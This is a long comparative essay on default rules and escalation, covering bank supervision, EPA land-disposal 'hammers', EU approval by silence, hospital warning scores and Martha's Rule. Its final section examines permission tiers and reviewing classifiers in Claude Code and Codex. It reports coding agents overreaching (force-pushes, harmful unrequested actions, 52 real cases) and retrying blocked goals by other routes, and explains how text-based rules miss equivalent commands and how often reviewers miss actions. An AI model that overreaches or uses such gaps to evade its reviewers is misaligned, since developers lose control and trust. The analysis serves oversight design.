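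In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that would reduce supervisors' discretion without adding a trigger. It would limit the term "unsafe or unsound practice" mainly to conduct likely to cause material financial harm. The case of Silicon Valley Bank offers some support for this change, because the inspector general found that the bank's examiners had concentrated on risk-management processes and paid too little attention to its bond losses. But the narrower definition could also make it easier for a bank's lawyers to contest action taken before harm is likely, when it is most useful.

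### Bans that take effect without the agency

Prompt corrective action still relies on the agency to act, because no receiver takes over on day 91 unless the agency appoints one. In 1984 Congress had tried a default that took effect without any agency action.

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. EPA published the main rules in May 1980, about two years late, and only after environmental groups had sued. By 1984 many in Congress also distrusted the agency's leadership. Its head, Anne Burford, had resigned the year before in a dispute over the clean-up of toxic sites.

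The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of November 1984 set deadlines for EPA to issue treatment standards that waste must meet before anyone could dispose of it on land. They also specified, in clauses lawyers call hammers, what would happen if EPA missed each deadline.

| Wastes | Deadline | If EPA had set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Hard hammer: no land disposal |
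| The "California list", including certain metals, cyanides and acids | 8 July 1987 | Hard hammer: no land disposal |
| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Soft hammer: landfills and waste ponds allowed on conditions |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Soft hammer, as above |
| Final third, and anything left over | 8 May 1990 | Hard hammer: no land disposal |

Under the soft hammer, a factory could keep sending untreated waste to a landfill or pond that met the law's minimum design standards if it certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. The hard hammer removed that option. An operator could still dispose of untreated waste on land by proving to EPA that the waste would not leak out for as long as it remained hazardous, but few operators could prove this.

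EPA met its deadlines when the default was severe but postponed some standards when it was mild. It issued the rules for the first two groups on time. In 1988 and 1989, when it faced only the soft hammer, it set standards for some of the wastes due and postponed others. It signed the rule for the final third, including the postponed wastes, on 8 May 1990, the last possible day.

EPA's record under ordinary deadlines was far worse. The 1984 amendments also gave it until February 1986 to decide whether to list certain other wastes as hazardous, with no consequence for missing the deadline. The Environmental Defense Fund sued in 1989, and EPA made its final decision on waste from dye and pigment factories in February 2005, 19 years late. Across environmental law, a 1985 study by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute found that EPA had met only 14% of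 its statutory deadlines.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hammers, because Congress put them on the tasks it cared about most, and EPA probably gave those tasks more staff for the same reason. But there is also good reason to expect hammers to work. A chemical company under an ordinary deadline gains from every month without a rule, whereas under a hard hammer it faces a total ban if there is no rule, so it wants EPA to finish and has reason to supply the data EPA needs. Legal scholars use the term "penalty default" for a default that is deliberately unwelcome to someone who can help avoid it.

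Speed may have reduced the quality of the rules. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 1990 rule because they let companies dilute some wastes without removing enough of the toxic chemicals. A hard hammer can also cause harm if it takes effect, since a factory with no lawful way to get rid of its waste may have to shut down or may dump it illegally. Congress reduced that risk by letting EPA postpone a ban for up to two years where the country lacked treatment capacity, and EPA did so for several groups of wastes in 1990.

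### When silence means yes

If a café can't open until the authority approves its permit, a slow authority can keep it closed just by not responding. Article 13(4) of the EU's Services Directive, which member states had to apply by the end of 2009, therefore treats a licence as granted if the authority doesn't respond in time. The authority must fix the period and publish it in advance. It may extend the period once, for a limited time, if the case is complex and it tells the applicant why before the original period ends.

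The time limit starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents, so an official who needs more time has an incentive to say one is missing. A licence granted because the authority missed the deadline also lacks conditions written for the particular business. For example, if a council would have let a café put tables outside until ten o'clock but doesn't reply in time, the neighbours may have no closing time to enforce.

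The directive has broad exceptions, including healthcare, financial services, transport, gambling and private security. Where it applies, a country may still choose a different default if an "overriding" public interest justifies it, including the legitimate interests of third parties such as the café's neighbours. Under Germany's general law on administrative procedure, approval by silence applies only where a specific statute provides for it. France made approval by silence the general rule for state authorities in 2014, after more than a century in which silence had usually meant refusal, but attached a long list of exceptions. The Netherlands used it for many building and environmental permits until 2024.

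Other EU laws sometimes rule out approval by silence altogether. In 2001 the Court of Justice held that Belgium could not grant certain environmental permits this way, because EU directives on waste, water and environmental assessment required the authorities to examine each application. Requiring examination is sensible here because a leaking landfill can pollute groundwater for decades, whereas a council can usually correct a bad café permit within weeks.

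There is little direct evidence on whether Article 13(4) speeds up decisions. Economists at the European Commission estimated in 2012 that the Services Directive would eventually raise the EU's output by about 0.8%. That estimate covers all the barriers that countries had removed and doesn't isolate the effect of the rule on silence.

American chemicals law shows the effect of such a default more clearly, because Congress reversed it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical. If EPA took no action in that time, the company could generally go ahead, whether or not EPA had reached a conclusion about the chemical's safety. Since June 2016, EPA has had to make a finding on the chemical's risk before production can start. EPA now often takes much longer than 90 days, partly because its reviews are more careful and partly because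 it has a backlog, and the company has to wait in either case.

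## Hospital warning scores and the nurse's authority to call for help

Unlike bank examiners, ward nurses often lacked the power to act on what they noticed. If a patient got worse at night, the nurse rang the junior doctor on duty, who might ring a more senior one, who might eventually ask the intensive care unit for help. Any of these people could be busy, asleep or unconvinced. In 1990 Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up a medical emergency team with intensive care skills and published a list of danger signs. Any nurse who saw one of the signs could call the team without a doctor's consent. The hospital is the principal here and the nurse is the delegate, who may call the team but leaves treatment to them.

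### Adding up small abnormalities

The Australian list used single readings as triggers, such as a pulse above 140. Britain's National Early Warning Score adds up smaller abnormalities instead. The Royal College of Physicians introduced it in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. According to *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, the National Health Service (NHS) in England made NEWS2 compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019.

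The nurse takes six measurements, notes whether the patient is on extra oxygen, and adds the points from the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017):

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen in the blood | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Breathing air or extra oxygen | Air | | Oxygen | |
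| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, responding only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

The total runs from 0 to 20. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) attaches a response to each band:

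| Score | Next readings | What the nurse must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within 12 hours | Carry on as normal |
| 1–4 | Within 4–6 hours | Assess the patient and decide whether to take readings more often or ask for help |
| 3 for any single measurement | Within 1 hour | Tell the patient's doctors, who decide whether to escalate |
| 5 or more | Within 1 hour | Tell the doctors immediately and request an urgent assessment by someone trained in acute illness |
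| 7 or more | Continuous | Tell a senior doctor immediately and get an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills |

Suppose a 70-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery. At eight in the morning all her readings score zero, but in the afternoon they change.

| Measurement | 2 pm | Points | 3 pm | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 | 25 | 3 |
| Oxygen in the blood | 95% | 1 | 94% | 1 |
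| Air or oxygen | Air | 0 | Oxygen | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 | 98 | 2 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 | 114 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2 | 1 | 38.6 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** | | **11** |

At 2 pm the total score is 6, so the nurse must request an urgent assessment and take new readings within the hour. This applies even though no single reading is extreme and a busy nurse could attribute each one to pain or a warm ward. By 3 pm the score is 11, so a critical care team must come, and the doctors should consider moving the patient to intensive care.

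A total can also hide one very bad sign. If the woman's only abnormality were new confusion, she would score 3, and under the 1–4 band she might wait six hours for her next readings. The rule for a single extreme value shortens that to one hour and brings in a doctor. Two rows of the table now apply to her, but they don't conflict, because each sets a minimum frequency of monitoring and a nurse who follows the stricter row also satisfies the milder one.

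Every set of readings produces a total, so the score covers every case. The escalation path is weaker because the chart uses words such as "urgent" and "immediately" without setting a time by which anyone must arrive, and it has no instruction for a nurse who calls and gets no response. Hospitals have to add both in their own policies.

### The trial in 23 hospitals

Early results for emergency teams looked very good. *A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* (Bellomo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2003) reported that cardiac arrests at a Melbourne hospital fell from 63 in the four months before the team started to 22 in a similar period afterwards. However, the staff had also gone through a long training programme, which may have accounted for some of the improvement.

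*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a much stronger test. The investigators randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as usual. The 12 spent four months preparing their staff, and the investigators then monitored all 23 hospitals for six months. The primary outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care.

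| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals with teams | Hospitals without |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Primary outcome | 5.31 | 5.86 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.19 | 4.68 |

Staff who had a team to call made nearly three times as many calls, but the primary outcome was only 9% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care.

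A commentary in the Canadian Medical Association Journal, *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, raised both this low rate of calling and the possibility that 23 hospitals were too few to detect a difference. Infrequent calling reduces the team's effect, which makes it harder to detect with so few hospitals. Suppose a prompt call prevents a third of these events. If staff call for only 30% of the patients who need it, the team prevents about 10% of events, which is close to the difference the trial measured and too small for it to confirm.

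The commentary also suggested that more sensitive criteria might find more patients who could benefit. For example, the 3 pm readings of the woman with a score of 11 would have met none of the trial's numerical criteria, which included more than 36 breaths a minute, a pulse above 140 and a systolic pressure below 90.

Other features of the trial made success hard to detect. Hospitals without the new teams already had cardiac arrest teams, and staff sometimes called them to patients whose hearts had not stopped. The primary outcome counted every unplanned admission to intensive care as a failure, though a team that finds a sick patient on a ward and moves her there has done its job. These admissions made up about four-fifths of the events counted in that outcome.

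A later analysis of the same hospitals, *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* (2009), covered 741,744 patients. It found fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths where a larger share of emergency calls came before an arrest or death. The result is encouraging but partly circular, since a hospital with fewer arrests for any reason will have a larger share of early calls.

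Reviewers still disagree about whether emergency teams reduce deaths. In 2015 Maharaj and colleagues pooled 29 studies and found that the teams were associated with about 13% fewer hospital deaths among adults, but most of those studies compared the same hospital before and after it introduced a team. A stricter Cochrane review in 2021 accepted 11 studies, four of them randomised, and concluded with low certainty that warning scores and emergency teams may make little or no difference to deaths. Hospitals adopted the teams before the question was settled. In 2005, the year MERIT was published, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in the United States made them one of the six parts of its campaign to save 100,000 lives.

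### Why nurses don't call

The nurses who failed to call had written permission to do so. Shearer and colleagues (2012) checked patients across several Australian hospitals and found that about 42% of those who met the criteria had not received the required response. In most of these cases, the staff had recognised that the patient met the criteria and were worried. Many believed they could manage the problem on the ward.

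Hierarchy partly explains why nurses delay calling the emergency team. Jones and colleagues (2006) surveyed 351 nurses at a hospital with an established team, and 72% said they would call the ward doctor first. The hospital had changed its rules, but nurses still had to work with the same doctors, who may resent being bypassed. A nurse is unlikely to be blamed for asking the doctor first.

Workload also matters, partly because the score adds to it. A patient whose score rises from the 1–4 band to 5 needs a set of readings every hour instead of every four to six hours. If this happens to three of a nurse's eight patients on the same night, the nurse has to take three sets an hour for them alone. Late readings delay the trigger, and until the nurse takes them, the chart won't show that the patient has reached the threshold.

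*Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes alarm fatigue among nurses, who tire of electronic sepsis warnings that interrupt them about patients who plainly don't have sepsis. People who approve software agents' actions all day have a similar problem. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports concern that sending every score of 5 or more to the on-call doctors would produce too many alerts to manage.

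Some hospitals therefore let experienced nurses stand down an alert, for example when the patient already has a treatment plan. I'm wary of calling this a failure to follow the rules, since a second urgent review of a patient whom a doctor has just treated may take that doctor away from someone sicker. But letting nurses stand down alerts brings back the judgement that the score was meant to replace, and the hospital needs a record of who stood the alert down and why.

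### Patients the numbers don't fit

A score can be complete and still give the wrong answer. A patient may look grey and frightened while every reading is normal. This is an axiological gap, like the one that let the assistant pay the same bill twice. The MERIT hospitals dealt with it by adding a last item to their list, which let staff, including nurses, call the team for any patient they were seriously worried about without having to name a reading or a diagnosis.

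The worry clause is a standard, and two nurses may apply it differently. It can safely be vague because a mistaken call takes up perhaps half an hour of the team's time, whereas a vague permission to fire a missile can lead to the deaths of an airliner's passengers. A nurse's worry is also decent evidence. Romero-Brufau and colleagues (2019) asked American nurses to rate their worry about each patient on every shift, and patients with high ratings were much more likely to go to intensive care within a day. NEWS2 gives no points for worry, but a worried nurse may still escalate a patient whose score is below 5.

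Other patients have readings that are abnormal for most people but normal for them. Some people with chronic lung disease live with low blood oxygen, and too much extra oxygen can make them retain dangerous amounts of carbon dioxide. NEWS2 gives them a separate oxygen scale, which a qualified clinician has to authorise.

| Reading | Points for oxygen level, usual scale | Points for oxygen level, lung disease scale |
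|---|---|---|
| 90%, breathing air | 3 | 0 |
| 97%, on extra oxygen | 0 | 3 |

The two scales can score the same oxygen reading in opposite ways, so choosing the wrong one is dangerous. A pneumonia patient whose lungs were previously healthy could fall to an oxygen saturation of 88% without scoring any points for it on the lung disease scale.

For other unusual patients, a hospital can change the thresholds for the individual. An endurance athlete with a resting pulse of 39 would score 3 at every check. In New South Wales, doctors can write altered calling criteria for a patient like this. The Royal College of Physicians (2017), by contrast, tells hospitals not to modify its charts, so a score of 5 means the same thing on every ward. Individual thresholds cut needless calls, but they need an expiry date. If a doctor accepts a systolic pressure of 85 on Monday because of a new drug, the same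 note could stop a nurse from calling on Thursday, when bleeding is causing the low pressure.

### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills was 13 when she injured her pancreas falling off her bike in 2021. She developed sepsis in hospital, and staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents campaigned for families to have their own way to escalate concerns, and English hospitals began introducing one in 2024.

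Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. Any member of staff who thinks a patient is deteriorating, and whose concerns aren't getting a response, can ask a different team for a review. Patients and families can do the same, usually by phone. The reviewer should be independent of the team treating the patient, and the family can't insist on a particular test or treatment, according to the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026). Patients and families therefore have the same kind of permission as the nurse, to call for help but not to decide on treatment. The rule also supplies the step missing from the NEWS2 chart, a way to get help when the usual request goes unanswered.

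NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) counts 19,177 calls from September 2024 to July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July. Penningtons Manches Cooper reports that 5,660 of them concerned acute deterioration. Of those, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 to another change in treatment.

The most detailed breakdown, NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), stops four months earlier.

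| Caller | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Most family calls turned out to be about something else, but many were still useful because they exposed delayed tests, medication problems or poor communication. Calls were also rare. England has about 1.5 million admissions a month, so even the July record amounts to roughly one call for every 900 admissions, though the rule does not yet cover every ward. The staff calls are more troubling. In NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), Martha's parents describe them as clear evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge still affect care.

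From June 2025, hospitals also recorded whether the patient's warning score should already have brought help. They had a score from before the call for 2,255 deterioration cases:

| Would the score have triggered escalation? | Cases | Led to a transfer or other change in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 439 | 82% |
| No | 1,816 | 69% |

In the 439 cases, the trigger had been met but somebody still had to ring the helpline, which suggests that the normal response was late, missing or inadequate. The score did not catch the other 1,816 cases. Patients whose score brought prompt help had no reason to use the helpline and don't appear in the table, so these figures don't show that scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients. There is also no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of these patients would have died without the call.

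The rule works best for a patient with a confident relative at the bedside. A survey of 2,047 people in September 2025 found that 32% had heard of it, and that people with more education were four times as likely to know of it. Researchers studying three hospitals found barriers for isolated patients, people with cognitive impairments and people who struggle with English. The daily question should help patients without visitors, but staff had asked it in only 78% of the deterioration cases recorded since June 2025. The government extended the rule to maternity and neonatal services in June 2026, and NHS England plans to have it in every emergency department by March 2028.

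### A trigger built from nurses' charting

Nurses often show worry before they report it, by checking a patient more often than the schedule requires, taking readings at odd hours or adding a comment to the record. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that few people look at those comments, even though a nurse's concern is a valid reason to step in before the vital signs change. The CONCERN system uses machine learning to find such patterns in electronic records and gives the whole care team a risk level based on them. In effect, this applies the "worried" clause even when the nurse hasn't called anyone.

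Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, described the plan for a randomised trial, and the team published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. In the trial, 37 hospital units in two American health systems used CONCERN for a year while another 37 gave their usual care. It covered 60,893 hospital stays.

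| Outcome | CONCERN units compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Risk of death at any given point in the stay | 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%) |
| Length of stay | About a tenth shorter |
| Risk of sepsis | 7% lower |
| Risk of unplanned transfer to intensive care | 25% higher |

The rise in transfers probably reflects staff acting sooner. Each of those transfers would have counted against the system under MERIT's primary outcome, which is a good reason not to judge a trigger by how often patients are moved to intensive care.

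A 36% reduction is very large for a system that only displays a risk level, and the result needs to be replicated elsewhere. The researchers randomised units rather than patients, and staff knew which units had the system. CONCERN also depends on nurses having time to chart. On a short-staffed ward they may take fewer extra readings and write fewer comments, and the system could then show a low risk for a patient who is deteriorating.

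Two other large studies suggest that how an alert reaches people matters as much as how a computer generates it. Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, sent its machine-learned warnings to remote nurses, who screened them before contacting the ward. Escobar and colleagues (2020) found about 16% lower mortality among patients who reached the alert threshold than among similar patients at hospitals where the system wasn't yet running, though they did not randomise the hospitals. In Saudi Arabia, Arabi and colleagues (2024) randomised the order in which 45 wards switched on a sepsis alert that used no machine learning and was based only on fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness. Among about 60,000 patients, the alert reduced deaths within 90 days by about 15%.

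## Permission tiers in two coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are software agents that write and run programs. A developer types a request such as "fix this bug", and the agent reads and edits files and runs commands, often on the developer's own computer. A wrong command can wipe a folder or publish a password, so both agents have permission tiers. The agent may take some actions freely, needs approval for others, and may not take the rest.

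Approval used to come mainly from the developer, who might face dozens or hundreds of requests a day and tire of them. Both companies now offer a second AI model that judges requests in the developer's place. The developer is still the principal and the agent the delegate, but requests can now be escalated to the second model first.

### Who approves by default

Anthropic's documentation describes six permission modes for Claude Code. They differ mainly in how they treat an action that would normally need approval.

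| Mode | What happens to the action |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the developer |
| Accept edits | File edits in the project run, and Claude Code asks about most other actions |
| Plan | The agent proposes a plan and normally edits nothing until the developer approves it |
| Auto | A reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, decides |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | It runs, with a few exceptions |

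Anthropic changed Claude Code's starting mode twice in 2026. In the spring, Claude Code asked the developer for permission by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. By November, auto mode was the default on every plan for developers working in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

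In the newest versions, Claude Code starts in Manual mode when another program runs it unattended. It then blocks any action that needs approval unless the program's author has arranged for it in advance. This makes Claude Code more restrictive when the developer is away, which is sensible because nobody is watching for mistakes.

OpenAI has kept the developer as the default reviewer. In September 2026 OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Desktop app users have to enable automatic review or full access in the settings before either appears in the menu. Cost is now little reason to avoid automatic review. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* lists the checks as free for users signed in with a ChatGPT account, and Anthropic stopped charging for such checks on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August.

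Codex has separate settings for access and approval, which Claude Code's modes partly combine. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox mode determines which files and networks a command can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. The three common sandbox modes allow reading only, writing within the project folder, or unrestricted access. The usual approval policy is to ask before leaving the sandbox, and another is never to ask. A third, stricter policy made Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set, but Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI had retired it by the end of August.

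### A force-push in Claude Code

Suppose a developer has opened a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge her changes into a shared project. She tells the agent, "Clean up the PR." The agent combines several untidy commits (saved sets of changes) into one, then tries to run `git push --force`, which replaces her branch's history on the server. If a colleague has added work to that branch, that work may disappear.

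In auto mode, Claude Code first checks the command against rules that the developer or her employer has written. It looks for a rule that refuses the command, then one that requires asking, then one that allows it, and applies the first match. According to Anthropic, a refusal overrides even a more specific permission. This order resolves the kind of conflict that the invoice note left open, but it also rules out some useful exceptions. If her employer refuses every command beginning with `aws`, which controls Amazon's cloud services, the developer can't allow the harmless `aws s3 ls`.

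The rules match the text of a command, so they can catch too little or allow too much. If the developer has allowed `git push *`, the agent can also run `git push --force` without review. If she has refused `git push *`, the rule still misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Auto mode suspends the broadest permissions, such as one covering every command that starts with `python`, because a Python program can do almost anything.

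If no rule matches, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, apart from some protected files such as Claude Code's own settings. A push is neither, so it goes to the classifier. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the classifier four tiers, in order of priority:

1. Hard refusals, which the developer can't lift by asking. The built-in one covers sending private data outside.
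2. Soft refusals, which include force-pushing and changing the live service that customers use.
3. Exceptions, which lift a matching soft refusal.
4. Explicit intent, which lifts a soft refusal if the developer has described the exact action.

"Clean up the PR" is too general to count as explicit intent, so the classifier should block the force-push. The user has to specify both the action and the branch, so "force-push this branch" is enough but "you can force-push" is not. Approval normally covers one push, so the next one needs a new approval.

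This order implies that an action matching neither kind of refusal goes ahead. The classifier therefore has a permissive closure rule, and its safety depends on how complete the list of refusals is. That list has grown from more than twenty rules in March to more than forty kinds of blocked action in the November documentation, though the two counts may divide the rules differently.

When the classifier blocks the push, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to finish, such as adding a new commit without replacing the old ones. The developer can also pick the blocked command from a list and let the agent retry it.

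Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the developer's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has opened. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to approve a push. But the classifier also lacks useful context. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

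### The same push in Codex

In Codex, the sandbox enforces many of the limits that text rules and the classifier enforce in Claude Code. By default, the operating system lets Codex edit the project folder but blocks its network access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox also makes the `.git` folder, which holds the project's history, read-only. Codex therefore needs approval to combine the commits and to push the result.

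Written rules in Codex can allow a command to run outside the sandbox, require approval for it or forbid it. In OpenAI's (2026) account of how its staff use Codex, for example, the agent may view and list pull requests without asking, needs approval for unfamiliar web addresses, and may not contact the text-sharing site pastebin.com. A rule that allowed every command beginning with `git push` would also allow a force-push, as in Claude Code.

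If no rule settles the matter, Codex asks to leave the sandbox. The request goes to the developer, or to a second Codex agent if she has turned on the feature that OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes. In the version documented in May 2026, this reviewer reads a shortened transcript, including the results of the agent's commands, and judges the exact command requested. Low-risk and medium-risk actions may run if the policy permits them. High-risk actions also need enough authorisation from the developer, and the reviewer refuses critical-risk actions. A force-push would probably count as high-risk, so the decision again depends on whether "Clean up the PR" authorises it.

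After a refusal, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer method or stop and ask. The developer can approve the refused command for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

The sandbox's restrictions apply however the agent writes a command. Without network access, `git -C . push` fails just as `git push` does. But Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so a badly written script could overwrite a day's unsaved work in the project folder before anyone reviewed it. Claude Code's classifier would normally review the command that starts such a script. Developers can also turn on Claude Code's own sandbox for shell commands alongside auto mode.

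### When the reviewer fails or keeps refusing

Both products have written defaults for the cases that the invoice note overlooked.

| Situation | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| No written rule matches | Reading and project edits run, and the classifier decides most other actions | Actions inside the sandbox run, and the reviewer decides requests to leave it |
| The reviewer fails or times out | The action does not run | The action does not run, and the agent learns that a timeout alone doesn't prove danger |
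| The reviewer keeps refusing | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in the session, Claude Code asks the developer | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in the same turn, Codex stops the turn |
| No person is present | The classifier still decides, and repeated refusals don't stop the run | If the policy is never to ask, there is nothing to review and the sandbox sets the limits |

Both products treat a missing verdict as a refusal. This is the right default for commands that may do permanent damage, since wrongly refusing a command usually delays the work by only a few minutes. According to *Permission modes*, the coding agent from the data company Snowflake instead shows the normal approval prompt when a check fails or is late, which works well if someone is at the keyboard.

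Codex has apparently closed a similar gap in its sandbox. Vaughan reports that since version 0.150.0, the Linux sandbox has blocked file requests when it can't determine which rule applies. Previously, some of these requests could get through.

Claude Code has an unusually complete escalation path for attempts to delete a critical folder, such as the developer's home folder. Auto mode normally skips the classifier and shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If the developer doesn't answer, Claude Code refuses the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further attempts without asking until she sends a new message. The small firm owner's note also needed a deadline and an instruction for what to do when it passed.

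The limits on repeated refusals reduce the reviewer's chances to make a mistake, since an agent that meets a refusal may try another route to the same result. Suppose the reviewer misses 17% of overreaching actions, the rate Anthropic measured in March, and the agent's attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 43% after three attempts and about 84% after ten. These figures are probably too high, because a reviewer that blocks one force-push is likely to block the next.

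In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached the limit. By November, it still refused the blocked action but let the agent keep working, so a few false alarms no longer end an overnight job. However, Anthropic had introduced the limit partly to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and unattended runs no longer have that protection.

### How carefully people read the prompts

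Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to its August figures. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless. Users reject proposed plans much more often, 39% of the time, but the comparison with command prompts is loose because a developer may reject a plan simply for being poor engineering.

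Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% whose rules had nearly the same effect, such as a rule allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without a sandbox or approvals.

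Anthropic also tested people's attention directly, in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's verdicts on the same commands. It published five of the counts below, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

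| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session but only about 5% of those they saw after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

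Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have caught 943 dangerous commands in this study, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on these as they did on dangerous commands overall. The second check added little because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

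The study probably exaggerates how inattentive developers are. The testers worked in a practice environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work. But she may also have been approving prompts for months, which could make her less careful, and the study didn't test that. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product. Clearly dangerous commands should also be among the easiest for a classifier to recognise.

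In a second comparison, Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 for harm. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. The model found that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

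However, Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode. A developer working on a live database may choose manual approval because mistakes there do more damage, and her sessions would contain more serious harm even if she read every prompt. The sample also included only flagged sessions, so neither percentage measures how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This recommendation is consistent with the testers' poor results if such prompts are rare enough that people read them.

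### Permission for something else

In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. These 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier first runs a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then a slower stage that reconsiders only what the filter has flagged.

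| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless calls, the second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40. It also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this trade because frequent false alarms would make long tasks impractical and might drive users back to bypass mode.

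Even if the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its refusals can be mistakes. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure). Among 10,000 actions, the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so five out of every six refusals would be mistakes. A developer who noticed this might start overriding refusals without reading them.

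The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It represents about 9 misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to spot.

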